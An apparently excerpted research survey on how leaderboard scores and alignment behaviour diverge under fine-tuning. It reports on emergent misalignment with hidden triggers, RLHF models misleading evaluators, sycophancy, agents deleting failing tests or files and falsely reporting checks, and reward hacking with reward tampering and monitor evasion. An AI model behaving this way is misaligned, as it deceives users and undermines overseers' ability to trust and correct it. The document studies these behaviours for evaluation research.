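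| UltraChat | SFT | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat | then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

The preference stage raised the Arena-Hard score by half in one case and more than doubled it in the other two. World knowledge fell each time by more than the margin of error. The changes in instruction following were too small to distinguish from measurement error, given margins of about 3.5 points on each score. Safety rose clearly only for Magpie, by 5 points.

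In the rows for SFT alone, Magpie has the highest Arena-Hard score of the three datasets and the lowest scores for instruction following and safety, while Tulu has the lowest Arena-Hard score and the highest scores for the other two. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, but they show that choosing a dataset by Arena-Hard can mean picking the worst one for instruction following and safety.

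Across a larger set of models, the amount and variety of SFT data predicted SOS-Bench scores better than how developers had selected it. Models trained on narrow data did badly even on the subject they were trained on. One trained on 400,000 maths examples scored 3.3 on maths, compared with 13.8 for Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 Instruct. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the SFT stage does more for alignment than the preference stage.

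That conclusion depends on treating world knowledge as a measure of honesty. The justification is that a model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know it. That's true, but knowledge tests mostly measure capability, so the third of SOS-Bench that tests knowledge has the same weakness as the Open LLM Leaderboard. The instruction-following and safety results are better evidence about alignment. On those, the preference stage helped a little in most cases, though far less than the Arena-Hard scores would suggest.

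The UltraChat rows are the closest comparison for the two reward-learning papers, which used the same data and also reported lower knowledge scores. A higher score from an AI judge, like the one on MT-Bench, could in principle come mostly from better presentation, and neither paper includes a test that would rule this out.

### Judges grading their own work

An AI judge may also favour replies that sound like its own. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. For example, if people chose a model's reply in 30% of contests, that model acting as judge would choose it in about 51%.

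Part of this self-preference may be ordinary error. A judge that gets a hard question wrong will probably also miss the mistake when it grades its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests for this by comparing how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for another model's wrong answer. Over 37,448 queries, only 51% of the apparent cases of self-preference remained statistically significant. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that when judges prefer their own answers, those answers are mostly better, though harmful cases persist.

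Self-preference doesn't always change a ranking. Dubois and colleagues re-ran AlpacaEval with three judges from different companies. Mistral Large gave itself a 45.5% win rate against the baseline, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus 28.2%. But all three judges ranked the five models in the same order, with Mistral Large below both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The bias matters more in a fine-tuning paper, where the judge or a closely related model may have generated the training data and the gap between models is only a few points.

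### The Leaderboard Illusion

Human voters don't share an AI judge's bias toward its own style, but a company can still prepare its models for them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best. Meta had 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4.

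Singh and colleagues argue that choosing the best of many scores inflates the published score. A rating near the middle of the scale based on *n* votes has a standard error of roughly 347/√*n* points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. If all 27 variants were equally good and received 3,000 votes each, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors, or 13 points, above that variant's true level by luck alone.

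LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the effect at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The rough formula gives 14, so the company's figure is plausible. LMArena is also right that the luck disappears as new votes come in after release.

But real variants aren't equally good at winning votes. If their true ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, picking the best of 27 would add about 40 points, and the gain would persist in fresh votes. Private testing is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models, with voters as the reward model. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a benchmark should help a developer find its best model. Users gain if the winner follows requests more faithfully, but the rating rises just the same if it wins by using more emoji and compliments.

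The two sides also disagree about open models' share of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of the Arena's contest data, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. LMArena replies that open models have 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about which models count as open. When Singh and colleagues add models whose weights anyone can download but whose training data is secret, their total for open models comes to 38.6%.

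Access to the data matters because a developer can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in their training mixtures from zero to 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a headline relative improvement of 112%. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that the same model would gain as much with human voters. That's a fair objection to the headline figure, but the experiment is still good evidence that training on one site's prompts and preferences can double a preference score.

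Both parties have something at stake. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. Cohere began the study after noticing that its model appeared in fewer contests than rival models did. LMArena started as an academic project and has since raised $150 million from investors.

### Llama 4 and the rules since

The best-known case came in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4. The version on the leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", wasn't the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests, added the downloadable version to the board, and changed its policies.

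A developer thus made one model for voters and another for users, which it would have had no reason to do if winning votes and serving users were the same goal.

By 2026 Arena had changed several rules. It labels a score "preliminary" if it is based on votes from before the model's release, and removes the label once enough new votes arrive. A company that submits a model before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had earlier found that 205 of 243 models had been removed from contests without notice, while the official list had only 47. Arena also filters out voters with abnormal voting patterns and gives more weight to contests between models that rarely appear.

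Arena has not adopted two of the main recommendations from Singh and colleagues: a limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. It still lets a company test as many variants as Arena's system can handle, shares those results only with that company, and gives it conversation data to help improve the model. A released model's current score probably reflects how much voters like it, but readers still can't see how many variants the company tested first.

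### Errors that voters don't catch

Even a fair vote depends on what a visitor can notice while reading two replies, and visitors often miss factual errors. In July 2026, Arena published a check of more than 2 million factual claims from replies in past contests, using AI search agents to estimate the probability that each claim was true. In text contests, 87% of claims were judged true. Replies contained five claims on average, and if errors were independent, only about half of five-claim replies (0.87⁵) would have no errors.

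Models that voters liked were only slightly more accurate than models they didn't. Most of the top models dropped in rating when accuracy counted for more. Arena suggests one reason is that a long answer full of facts looks thorough and wins votes, but each extra fact is another chance to be wrong.

Visitors can now choose a ranking that combines the two. It fits one set of ratings θ to both kinds of outcome by minimising

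$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}}(\theta)+w\,L_{\text{facts}}(\theta)$$

where each *L* measures how badly the ratings predict the outcomes, and the weight *w* is 25% by default. In the factual part, the reply with the higher average probability of truth wins. A reply that makes no checkable claims loses nothing, so a model could do well on facts alone by saying very little, and the votes are there to prevent that.

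The AI fact-checkers will make mistakes, and Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* warns that they are pedantic in ways that may not match what people find useful. The correlation may also be weak partly because leading models differ little in accuracy. But the result is consistent with the experiment in which a false fact barely changed an AI judge's verdict. People and AI judges both seem to overlook factual errors, so they can agree with each other without either being a good guide to the truth.

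### Inside a model that climbed

One fine-tuned model allows a closer look at what a higher ranking can consist of. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a preference method that resembles DPO but needs no reference model. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a margin by which the preferred response should lead. Dividing by the length means that a response doesn't score lower just for having more tokens.

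Its developers applied it to Gemma-2-9b-it, Google's own chat version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2:

| Test | Gemma-2-9b-it | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 51.1 | 72.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 40.8 | 59.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 72.7 | 72.2 |

On the Chatbot Arena, the model moved from 36th place to 25th. This is much more convincing than a win with an AI judge alone, because real visitors confirmed the improvement. The model's scores on maths and knowledge stayed flat, so it probably rose because voters liked a change in how it behaved, not simply because it had become more capable.

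Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tried to find out what. They used a crosscoder, a small network that learns to describe the internal activity of two models with one shared list of features. Researchers can then see which features belong more to one model than to the other, and sort them by what they seem to represent. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports these changes from the original model to the SimPO version:

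| Kind of feature | Change |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | +151.7% |
| Handling of several languages | +43.8% |
| Safety mechanisms | +32.8% |
| References to itself as a model | −44.1% |
| Managing hallucination (invented facts) | −68.5% |

The first three support reading a higher ranking as better alignment. Instruction following, the listed quality closest to doing what a user asks, grew most. These results don't fit the view that SimPO taught the model only attractive formatting.

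The last row shows a change for the worse that votes would be unlikely to reveal. A visitor can see at once whether a reply followed the instructions, but would have to look things up to find an invented fact. A model that hedges less may even win more votes because it sounds more certain. MMLU wouldn't reveal the change either, since a model can answer as many questions correctly as before and still be more likely to make something up when it lacks the answer.

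These percentages describe internal features, and the labels are the researchers' interpretation. A fall of 68.5% doesn't mean that the model invents facts 68.5% more often, or even more often at all. Checking the factual claims in a few hundred replies from each version would show whether it does, and whether the model rose on the leaderboard partly by becoming less honest.

### Watching what agents do

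Votes work best for a single reply that a person can read in a minute. Arena no longer relies on them for longer jobs. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, assigns a model to each session at random, so differences in results reflect the models rather than the kind of people who choose them. It records what happens while people use the model for their own work. Arena started with five signals, including whether the user marked the task a success, whether the model fixed a mistake when the user pointed it out, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist.

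Users may also approve work without noticing that it is flawed. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present it as complete. If an agent deletes the failing tests, the programmer may see that everything passes and approve the work.

In October 2026, Arena added a separate Alignment Index, built from 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models. It counts failures such as acting without permission, attributing something to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished or checked work. Newer generations of models did better, so alignment in this sense has improved alongside capability. But some of the best models still deleted files without permission or reported checks they had never run. The index compares finished products from different companies, which differ in far more than their fine-tuning method, so it can't show whether one method aligns a given model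 better than another.

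## Fine-tuning experiments in which scores and behaviour moved apart

To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, researchers measure one model's test scores and behaviour before and after further training. They have run many of these experiments since 2022, and in several, scores and behaviour changed in different directions.

### Better behaviour, lower scores

The oldest well-known case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that only continued text. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked responses. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations (SFT), trained a reward model on the rankings, and then used PPO to train the fine-tuned model against that reward model. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

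Contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is good evidence of better alignment, because people judged the responses, and the prompts resembled real requests.

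Meanwhile, scores on several public benchmarks fell. With worked examples in the prompt, the largest models scored:

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning with figures in a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense inference) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
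| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Researchers call such losses an alignment tax. To reduce it, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the RLHF objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

The new term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text *z*, and γ sets its weight. The last column of the table shows the resulting version, which OpenAI called InstructGPT. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. On a smaller model, even 100 times the usual β did not recover all of the lost performance, and it greatly reduced the reward.

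The extra term hardly changed the contractors' preferences. Two models that people liked about equally therefore differed by 18 points on SQuADv2.

The table also shows that a leaderboard's choice of tests can determine whether the same training appears to help or hurt. The average of the first four scores falls from 56.0 for GPT-3 to 45.6 after plain RLHF. With TruthfulQA included, the average rises from 49.8 to 51.5. These averages are only an illustration, because the tests use different scoring methods.

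Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two large collections of public language tasks, FLAN and T0, which resemble benchmark questions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. This is probably because classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

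### The tax shrinks

The alignment tax depended on model size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, reports that RLHF severely lowered the test scores of small models. But after RLHF, its models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on tests without worked examples and as well as before on tests with them. RLHF also improved the programming scores of models already trained on code, perhaps because they followed instructions better.

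Training harder can bring the tax back. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that benchmark losses grew as the reward rose. The best compromise among the methods it compared was simply to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Setting α = 0 gives the old model and α = 1 gives the new one, so a developer can choose how much benchmark performance to trade for reward.

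*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) improved models' alignment by changing how AI systems are portrayed in the pretraining data. The models' average score over seven benchmarks fell by 2 to 4 points, though their scores on MMLU and the instruction-following test IFEval were roughly unchanged. The different order of the training data may account for part of the drop.

A fall of 2 to 4 points is larger than the headline gain Li and colleagues reported. A developer who chose between versions by average score would have rejected these better-behaved models. Choosing by score would also have meant keeping plain GPT-3 over the first RLHF version on four of the five tests above.

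### Ordinary training data, weaker refusals

Fine-tuning can also make behaviour worse. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat as a customer might. Both are chat models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5, with 5 reserved for replies that fully carried out the instruction. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies graded 5. When people graded a sample of the replies, they mostly agreed with GPT-4 about which ones were harmful.

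For three of the GPT-3.5 models, Qi and colleagues also measured MT-Bench, on which the original model scored 8.00:

| Training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% | 91.8% | 7.46 |
| 10 harmless conversations with an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 0% | 87.3% | 6.62 |
| Alpaca, an ordinary set of helpful answers | 5.5% | 31.8% | 6.68 |

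(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

The model that became most harmful kept the highest MT-Bench score. Its drop of 0.54 points could be noise, given the rough margin of error described earlier for MT-Bench. It also did better than the original on three of seven legal tasks and worse on the other four. Someone who looked only at these scores would think the model was slightly worse in general, or perhaps no worse, and would not know that it now carried out nine in ten harmful instructions.

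Alpaca is more relevant to ordinary fine-tuning, because nobody designed it to do damage. MT-Bench fell by 1.32 points, which is too much to be noise, so a developer would have had some warning that something was wrong. But the developer would have seen only a drop in general quality and would naturally have looked for better helpfulness data, which might not restore the refusals.

Llama-2-7b-Chat showed the same pattern, starting from a lower harmfulness rate. Its rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after fine-tuning on Dolly, another ordinary dataset. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Adding examples of refusals helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was still 22.1% when 1,000 of them were mixed into Alpaca.

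A model that obeys a harmful request goes against the intentions of its developers, and presumably of the customer who trained it on Alpaca only to get a better assistant, even if it does exactly what the user making the request intends.

These results are relevant to the chat model of Zeng and colleagues, which was also trained on helpful dialogues, from UltraChat. But their starting model had gone through SFT and not the heavy safety training of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, so there was less safety behaviour for further training to erode.

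### Narrow training, broad misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests where the assistant's answer always contained a security flaw, which the user had not asked for and the assistant did not warn about. The resulting model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the model praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice.

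Training on secure code did not have this effect, so programming data alone was not the cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, extended the comparison to advice. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong advice in any of several fields, such as car maintenance, but not after training on correct advice in the same fields. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, with a matched secure-code version of each for comparison. Alignment fell in all four after training on insecure code.

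The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing that they drew interesting answers. On 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

TruthfulQA, one of the six tests on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, might have revealed the misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, misaligned answers on TruthfulQA rose by 19.5 percentage points. If a model's score fell by that much on TruthfulQA and stayed the same on the other five tests, its leaderboard average would fall by about 3.3 points. The second leaderboard dropped TruthfulQA, so it might not have shown the misalignment at all.

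### Capability and misalignment measured side by side

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test, a benchmark called EMERGE, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment, producing 104 models. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous advice, on questions outside the subject of the training data. They also measured capability on ARC, GSM8K and IFEval, which have all been part of the Open LLM Leaderboard at some point.

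Because some behaviours were common before training and others rare, they expressed each increase as a share of the room left for it to grow:

$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

If a model deceived in 10% of its answers before training and 28% after, Δ would be 0.18/0.90, or 0.2. A value of 0 means no change and 1 means that every answer shows the behaviour. Averaged over the training datasets, the results were:

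| Model | Capability (points) | Misaligned behaviour (Δ) | Coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.7 | 0.565 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.7 | 0.306 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | 0.236 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.3 | 0.220 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −5.9 | 0.217 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.6 | 0.197 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.3 | 0.079 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.2 | 0.001 | −0.1 |

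For three of these models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B, capability scores rose slightly while misaligned behaviour grew by about a fifth of the maximum possible increase. Gemma-3-12B's capability score rose by 1.3 points, nearly as much as the headline gain Li and colleagues reported, although the tests differ. Qwen3-8B's capability average rose even though the model gave far fewer coherent answers to the behaviour questions.

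Capability scores were of some use as a warning. Ministral lost the most capability and became the most misaligned, though Domingues and colleagues caution that some of its bad answers may reflect lost ability. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed. The researchers suspect that their training method, LoRA, didn't reach enough of that model's unusual architecture.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. Misaligned behaviour hardly increased in the controls, so the bad answers caused the change, rather than fine-tuning in general. This is more reassuring than Qi and colleagues' results with Alpaca. The difference may come from the gentler training, the newer models or the quality of the answers.

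Even an alignment score can miss large differences in behaviour when it is a single number. Domingues and colleagues also put the eight original questions to all 104 models and compared pairs with identical misalignment rates. In 68% of those pairs, the increase in at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20 between the two models. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions, yet discrimination rose by 0.18.

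### How easily the effect disappears, or seems to

Schreiber and Goldstein offer the main evidence that emergent misalignment is uncommon. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, with secure code as the control, and ran each experiment with two random seeds. Only two models, Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, became misaligned in both runs, while three did in one run and seven in neither.

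They conclude that large models are more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size and saw sizeable effects even in a 4-billion-parameter model. The choice of data probably explains much of the disagreement. Insecure code was one of the weaker datasets in EMERGE, and many of the others contain bad advice or bad behaviour in plain language.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code by step 8 of about 40 but showed almost no sign of misalignment. By the end, its alignment score was 3.06 points lower than the secure-code version's on a ten-point scale. Most of the damage therefore came after the model had nearly learned the task, and a developer who watched only the task score would have had little reason to stop at step 8 or to worry at step 40.

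In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping training early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. But a copy counted as safe if 720 graded answers showed no statistically significant difference from the control, so small effects could have gone unnoticed.

Another apparent remedy is to add good data. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat. The models could then pass the usual tests but still misbehave when a prompt asked them to format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code training data.

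Mixing the two kinds of data had a similar result. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, but rose to 22.3% and 31.2% when the Python instruction was added.

In a further experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this mixture gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its score on TruthfulQA, the leaderboard test most likely to detect ordinary emergent misalignment, matched the original model's. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The same message about a road trip produced no misaligned answers.

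### Approval without truth

In the experiments described so far, readers could usually recognise the bad behaviour easily. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied errors that people miss, using two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a hard problem.

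The starting models had 7 billion parameters and had already gone through SFT on good examples. The team then trained them with PPO against three different rewards:

- For questions, a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments.
- Also for questions, a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.
- For programs, a reward for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, because a pilot study found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

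They hired 35 people for the questions and ten students for the programs, gave them three or ten minutes for each item, and paid more for correct judgements. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were judging. After RLHF they approved the output more often in all three cases, although it was barely more often correct:

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong output judged correct, before and after |
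|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%. After the model was trained with RLHF on judgements of arguments, evaluators who read its explanations were wrong more than half the time.

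After training, the models wrote more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Their programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tend to write. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

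The controls make the result convincing. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained on correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning, was the cause. The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they were not putting in less effort. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward.

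Few people can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, so with these time limits the experiment measures how hurried readers judge a long text. Expert reviewers with a whole afternoon would presumably catch more. But Arena visitors and contractors who rate responses are often in a hurry too, and many reward models are trained on their ratings.

A well-known case outside the laboratory is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and rash plans. OpenAI later said that its offline tests had looked good and that users in a trial had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing it three days later.

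OpenAI thought the sycophancy came partly from a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited it. Because the update combined several changes, nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. The case is still valuable because OpenAI was trying to improve the product and had both kinds of evidence that leaderboards offer, test scores and user approval.

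### Learning which users to flatter

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models of up to 14 billion parameters on conversations with simulated users, using the user's predicted satisfaction as the reward. Half of the users wanted sound advice and half wanted validation, such as a 23-year-old aspiring model who hoped to hear that smoking was a good way to stay thin. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct told her to go for it, but gave careful advice to a stressed new parent who also asked about smoking.

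An average over all users would partly hide this kind of selective harm, so Eshuijs and colleagues measured the gap between the two groups. When acting as therapists, larger models exploited vulnerable users less and still earned high rewards. So approval and good behaviour don't have to conflict if a model can find a reply that is both kind and sound. Larger models were worse when they gave general advice or discussed politics.

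They also tried to predict which models would become harmful from their scores on seven safety benchmarks before training. A sycophancy test predicted harm well in the general-advice setting, with a correlation of −0.87 between safer scores and later harm. Most of the other benchmarks did not predict harm reliably. Safer scores on DiscrimEval, a test of discrimination, correlated with less harm in the therapy setting (−0.64) but more harm in the political one (0.65). With 11 models and so many comparisons, some of these correlations may be due to chance, but they give little reason to trust one safety score to predict behaviour after further training.

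### Good in chat, bad at work

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task, for example by making a test report success whatever the program does. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns from reward hacking. They began with a pretrained model, told it about possible hacks through extra training documents or its prompt, and trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved on unrelated tests.

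The team then applied ordinary RLHF with chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions with tools. Dubiński and colleagues note that this is another case of misalignment that depends on context. A preference leaderboard based on conversations would have tested the model only where it behaved well.

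Ordinary safety training can work better than this if it covers more situations. Eshuijs and colleagues list such broader training among the successful remedies in the Anthropic study, along with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable. They also note that Anthropic used a closed model and published few training details, so others can't easily check how general the result is.

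A team at the UK AI Security Institute has since rebuilt the procedure outside Anthropic and released the code. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the team covers both ways of telling the model about hacks and reports finding the effect only in part.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a larger version of the experiment, in which Anthropic trained "Hacker-Opus", a model the size of its Opus models, on 80 production environments it knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. It stayed aligned in tests where nothing obvious was grading it. The model therefore behaved worse when there was a score to win, whereas the usual worry is that models behave well only when they are being tested. Asking it an ordinary question about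 its values would have made it seem better aligned than it was.

### Did the researchers build the gap themselves?

Many of these models went wrong because somebody trained them to, at least on some narrow task. A critic can fairly say that nobody fine-tunes an assistant on poisoned recipes, and that such experiments reveal nothing about a method like SPIN or IRFT. The experiments differ a lot in how far this objection applies:

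| Experiment | What the model learned from | Deliberately flawed? |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, harmful examples | Harmful answers | Yes |
| Insecure code and bad advice | Wrong answers on a narrow subject | Yes |
| Anthropic's reward-hacking study | Real coding tasks that the team knew to be hackable | Partly |
| Wen, Zhong and colleagues, programs | The two easiest tests | Partly, to imitate hurried evaluators |
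| Wen, Zhong and colleagues, questions | Rewards learned from people's judgements | No |
| Qi and colleagues, Alpaca | Ordinary helpful answers | No |
| The GPT-4o update | Several rewards, including user ratings | No |

The objection is strongest against emergent misalignment. The controls in EMERGE showed near-zero results, and in the OpenAI study, natural, human-written data made models broadly misaligned only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. A developer with a clean dataset probably faces little risk from this effect. Dubiński and colleagues reply that real training data is rarely perfectly clean, and that a small share of bad examples may be enough to leave a hidden trigger. Their models trained on data with 5% insecure code still misbehaved when the prompt resembled that data.

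The objection has much less force against the last three rows, where the training was of a kind that developers use every day. Other evidence from ordinary training concerns confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared base models with the fine-tuned versions of the same models on 22,267 factual questions. Base models rarely made mistakes with high confidence, on 0.2% to 0.5% of questions. Fine-tuning made such mistakes much more common. The study also measured calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

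$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_k-\text{confidence}_k\big|$$

where group *k* contains *n_k* of the *n* answers. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the error rose from 0.017 to 0.264. A model that is 90% confident on average and right 64% of the time would have an error of about that size. Leaderboards that only count correct answers don't register the change, since a wrong answer costs the same at any level of confidence. Users don't see these probabilities either, so the harm depends on whether the model's wording also becomes too certain.

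OpenAI notes that training checkpoints of several of its frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader wants, without any special prompt. This reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to bad behaviour, but it could make a model's behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. The model, which nobody had trained to misbehave as an experiment, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic said afterwards that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It also found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common across its production models over time, and it has added tests for this behaviour.

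These cases don't show how often scores and behaviour move apart in ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers chose most of the datasets and models because they expected trouble, and failures like the GPT-4o update get more attention than uneventful updates. Estimating the rate would require picking training runs without knowing how they turned out and measuring both scores and behaviour in each one. Researchers could already do much of this by running EMERGE on models trained with UltraChat and UltraFeedback, datasets that many alignment methods use.

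## Comparing fine-tuning methods on alignment itself

Researchers can find out whether one fine-tuning method aligns a model better than another by training copies of the same model with each method and testing how the copies behave. One small study has done nearly that. Other projects have developed broader tests of behaviour and ways of checking those tests, but they don't compare fine-tuning methods in this way.

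### Four methods from one starting model

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, started from LLaMA-7B after SFT on ordinary instructions. They trained copies of it with PPO, DPO, KTO or ORPO on about 20,000 further examples, roughly half of them about safety. KTO resembles DPO but learns from single responses labelled good or bad. ORPO adds a term to the SFT objective that favours the preferred response, and needs no reference model. For comparison, they also used PPO's reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from the SFT model.

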